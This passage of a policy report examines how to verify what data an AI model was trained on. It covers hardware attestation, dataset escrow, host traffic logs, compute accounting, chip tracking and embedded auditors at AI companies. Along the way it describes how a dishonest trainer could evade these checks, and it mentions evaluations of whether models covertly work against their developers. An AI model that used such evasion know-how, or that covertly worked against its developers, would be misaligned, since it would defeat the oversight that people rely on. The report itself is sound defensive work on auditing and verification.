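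The site's operator can record the identity keys of its processors and GPUs when it installs them, and the verifier can accept reports only from those chips. A report forged with a key extracted from any other chip would then be rejected. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that their device could also be planted while the hardware is in transit, so the operator should buy the machines itself and inspect the memory slots. The verifier then has to trust the operator instead of the trainer, which helps only if the trainer cannot bribe or pressure the operator.

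Alternatively, the verifier can own the trusted hardware. The trainer checks that the verifier's machine is running an agreed replay program, then sends it the encrypted data and the training record. The program replays randomly chosen steps and outputs only whether the results match the record. This uses the TEE for its original purpose, protecting someone's data from the machine's operator, and the verifier has no reason to forge the result. An attack on the hardware would not help a false claim pass, but it would expose the trainer's data, so the trainer may refuse this arrangement. Replaying a sample of steps can also miss a few undeclared batches.

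## Third-party custody of data, machines and logs

A trainer who refuses to send data to the verifier's machine may still accept a custodian that both sides trust. The custodian can hold the data, the machines or the logs, but it can vouch only for what it holds. A custodian with only a copy of the dataset doesn't know what else the trainer's machines read, and even one that runs the machines doesn't know what the trainer did to the weights after they were copied elsewhere.

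### Escrow of the dataset

In escrow, the trainer deposits a copy of D with an agent, who releases it or answers questions about it under conditions set by contract. The agent should rebuild the Merkle root from the files on the day they arrive, using the nonces if the leaves have them. An encrypted copy that the agent cannot read may turn out years later to be noise.

After a successful check, the root can still be opened whatever the trainer does. The trainer can no longer lose or delete the dataset when a lawsuit begins. The agent can also search D for near-copies of a disputed passage without showing the rest to anyone, so the accuser no longer has to rely on the trainer's own search. Storing fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each takes about 60 terabytes, which would cost only $1,200 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte.

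But an escrowed copy, like a bare root, supports neither the inclusion claim nor the exclusivity claim.

### A data trust that supplies the data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a trust that would collect training data and license them to developers, so the verifier would not have to take the trainer's word for what D contains. Before handing over a dataset, the trust would plant secret pairs of an input and a key. A model trained on the data should produce the key when given the input, and the trust would test this by querying the finished model. The developer must be unable to find the pairs, the model must learn them in a single pass over the data, other models must almost never produce the keys, and the pairs must not make the model noticeably worse. Whether any method could meet all four conditions was an open question when the proposal appeared in 2023.

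The trust has to plant the pairs before it computes the root. If it gives each developer different marks so that it can trace a leaked copy, each developer's dataset has a different root. The verifier should therefore get the root from the trust, not the trainer.

The marks support the inclusion claim, at least for the marked part of the data, but a model trained on 2, 4 and 12 would learn them too. To test exclusivity, the trust asks for checkpoints and replays a sample of the segments between them. Like any replay, this can miss a few undeclared batches. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* adds a clue that is easier to obtain, based on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computation used. The trust can compare the prediction with the result. If a developer requested one trillion tokens and the model performs as if it had been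 trained on three trillion, the developer may have used undeclared data. But better filtering or a better design could also explain the result, and 100 million tokens of stolen text would hardly change the performance.

For the last link, from the checked weights to the model in use, the trust sends a hash of the final weights to the developer's cloud provider, which refuses to deploy any other weights. A developer with its own servers can avoid this check. In that case, if the trust has a copy of the checked weights, it could send secret, unusual inputs to the deployed model and compare its probabilities with those of the copy. If only the developer has a copy, the trust can do little, according to the proposal.

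### A host that logs traffic or runs the training

A cloud host controls the connections of the machines it rents out. If the machines start empty, everything the run reads, including the undeclared 12, has to come in through a connection the host can log.

A log of how much data arrives is nearly useless here. A hundred million tokens of stolen text take up about 400 megabytes, or 0.0007% of a 60-terabyte dataset, and a few repeated downloads could explain a discrepancy of that size. The finished weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a trainer could also bring in a hidden ancestor model with the data. The host therefore has to log the contents of what arrives. It can hash every file, admit only the committed documents and the declared program, and then close the connections until the run ends. The trainer must let the host, or an attested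 data loader, see the files unencrypted, because the host cannot match encrypted files to the root.

When the run ends, the host hashes the final weights as it releases them, and customers can compare that hash with the hash of the model they use.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a blunter control on traffic that would not require the host to see any code. The host would give a group of chips (128, for example) high-bandwidth connections to each other but very little bandwidth to the outside. The outside connection could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the gradients that machines must exchange to train a large model together. This would help a verifier who worries that servers meant for customers are secretly being used for training, but it wouldn't stop a small fine-tuning job that fits within one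 group.

A neutral operator can also run the training itself. The operator rebuilds the root, generates the starting weights from the agreed seed, runs every step, and signs the hashes of the inputs and the final weights. This avoids both spot checks, which can miss tampered steps, and the cost of a second run. Four poisoned batches could get in only as documents of D or as part of the program, so someone the verifier trusts still has to inspect both.

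Custody is difficult in practice because trainers intervene during large runs. They go back to an earlier checkpoint after a crash, lower the learning rate, or skip a batch that caused trouble. The operator has to record each intervention as part of the program and refuse any that brings in a file from outside.

The operator also sees the trainer's data and methods unless the job runs inside a TEE. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" for rival states. A publisher and an AI company have an easier problem because they only need an operator that either of them could sue.

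### Compute accounting

A host that knows how long its machines worked can also test whether the declared run explains all of that work. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs two such pairs, one to send the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how the weight should change. For a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens, this gives

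6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run needs 500,000 processor-hours. That is about three weeks on 1,000 processors, and it costs $1 million at $2 per processor-hour. If the logs show that the 1,000 processors worked for 600 hours instead of 500, the trainer has to explain the extra 100,000 processor-hours, which would have been enough to train the model on another 3 trillion tokens.

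A 1% error in the logs could hide 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train the model on 150 billion tokens. That is the length of about a million novels, or five times the number of books in Books3. The table compares this with smaller additions to the same run.

| Undeclared training | Tokens | Time on one processor | Share of the declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 250 planted documents from the poisoning experiments | 420,000 | 50 seconds | 0.000003% |
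| A small collection of stolen text | 100 million | 3.3 hours | 0.0007% |
| Everything a 1% error could hide | 150 billion | 5,000 hours | 1% |

Even 1% may be optimistic, because the speed of the processors is uncertain too. A trainer who reports 380 trillion operations per second but achieved 400 trillion gains 26,000 unaccounted-for processor-hours, enough to train on almost 800 billion tokens. The verifier can narrow this gap by rerunning some of the declared steps on the same kind of machine and timing them. Crashes and abandoned experiments also use processor time, so the trainer has to declare them too.

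Accounting can't detect a substitution, because a stolen batch takes as much computation as the licensed batch it replaces. Nor can it detect an ancestor that someone else trained, because downloading a model takes almost no computation. Accounting works best against a long undeclared phase on the logged machines, such as pre-training on a private dataset before the official run. Detecting substitutions and outside ancestors requires replay or proofs of the declared steps.

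Scher and Thiergart describe accounting as a way to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others verify the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. To verify an entry, an inspector could rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, an idea they credit to Shavit (2023) and then-unpublished work by Baker and colleagues. Alternatively, a secure processor next to each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory for the inspector to compare with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They doubt that power consumption alone would reveal what a chip is doing if its owner wants to hide it.

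A leftover of 1% matters much less for such a limit than for the exclusivity claim, because it is too small to train a second large model.

### Machines nobody has declared

The accounts also cover only the machines the custodian knows about. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because there are few chip makers to monitor. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server, but anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the answers.

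They warn that a trainer could spread a large run over many small sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. For claims about data, no site is small enough to ignore. At the speeds assumed above, a single processor under a desk could train the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in an afternoon, if it had enough memory. No chip registry will track every processor's use closely enough to rule this out.

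A hidden machine can make the exclusivity claim false only if something it computed gets into the model, as starting weights, a swapped checkpoint, or an edit after the run. A verifier who checks the hashes at those points and asks where D came from doesn't need to know how many other processors the trainer owns.

The people who set up such a machine know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims, and an auditor who works inside the company is well placed to conduct the interviews.

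### Auditors inside the company

A resident auditor can look for folders missing from the official list, invoices for extra machines, and engineers who used those machines. This makes a dishonest trainer more likely to be caught, though it is not proof.

Two leading developers admitted such auditors in late 2026. In October, Anthropic admitted six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners.

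Anthropic says it cannot publish some information for commercial reasons, such as information about compute and training, and instead offers evaluators deep access to its information. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also promised that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes". METR can therefore examine training, but its task is to assess risk, and neither promise commits anyone to compare the data a model was trained on with a list of declared data.

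OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The statement puts training data explicitly in scope. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The needs are again about the behaviour of models:

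| Assessor | What it examines | Training material it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data, checkpoints, records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and the model's attempts at tasks during training |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

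The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. An assessor with any of these assignments might find undeclared data by chance, but could finish the job without learning whether D is complete.

The assessors also have little time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its staff six weeks from early December. Transluce adds that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

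The missing messages would be a serious gap for a claim about training data, because internal documents have so far done more than model tests to expose disputed data in court.

### What the developers may withhold

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into them. OpenAI may ask assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

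Apollo Research may publish what an OpenAI engineer tells it informally only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters even more for undeclared data, such as a folder of pirated books that the team also trained on. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can approach the assessors, but the assessors must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer with something to report may prefer to go to a lawyer.

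METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked from inside the company at how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers. Redactions were less of a problem earlier that year, when METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

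A committee of the British parliament asked for the complete November report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

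A finding about training data could survive redaction better, because the answer to "did you find any training data outside D?" is yes or no and reveals nothing to competitors. The verifier should have the contract guarantee a short statement that the trainer cannot redact. It would give the dataset root, the hash of the weights, the systems the auditor searched and the answer. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgment, but they would know exactly what the auditor had vouched for.

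### Who the custodian depends on

That trust is worth little if the custodian depends on the trainer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.

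METR is funded by donations rather than audit fees, and its *Updates* mention commitments of around $71 million over six months. But its research relies on access and free model use that the companies provide. It has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in part of Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate to establish its conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence. Gyges's point about revocable access seems to me the harder one to answer, because a single critical review does not show what METR would do if its access were at stake.

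Other custodians have more ordinary conflicts of interest. A cloud host earns $1 million from the training run in the example above and perhaps a few thousand dollars from certifying its logs, so it has a strong incentive to please the trainer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is more open to question, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

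It would help if the trainer paid into a fund and the verifier or a regulator chose the custodian. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests financing its trust from a share of developers' revenue, with disclosure of the board's funding, strict rules on conflicts of interest and oversight by independent organisations. It also warns that a government that pays for the trust could demand access to the data for its intelligence services. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

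Splitting custody makes collusion harder. If an escrow agent holds the dataset, a separate company hosts the machines, and each publishes its own hashes, a trainer has to corrupt the host to hide an extra file, or the escrow agent to change the dataset afterwards. To corroborate the host's traffic log, the verifier still needs an independent record of the same traffic, such as one from a network tap.

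Every additional custodian is also another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. It still had two security incidents in the spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses.

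An escrow agent with copies of several companies' training data would be a far more attractive target for thieves. Once the agent has confirmed that its copy of a dataset matches the committed root, it can encrypt the copy, take it offline and split the key with a second party, so that a thief would have to break into both. This makes each search of D slower and more expensive, but it is practical if D is opened only twice a year.
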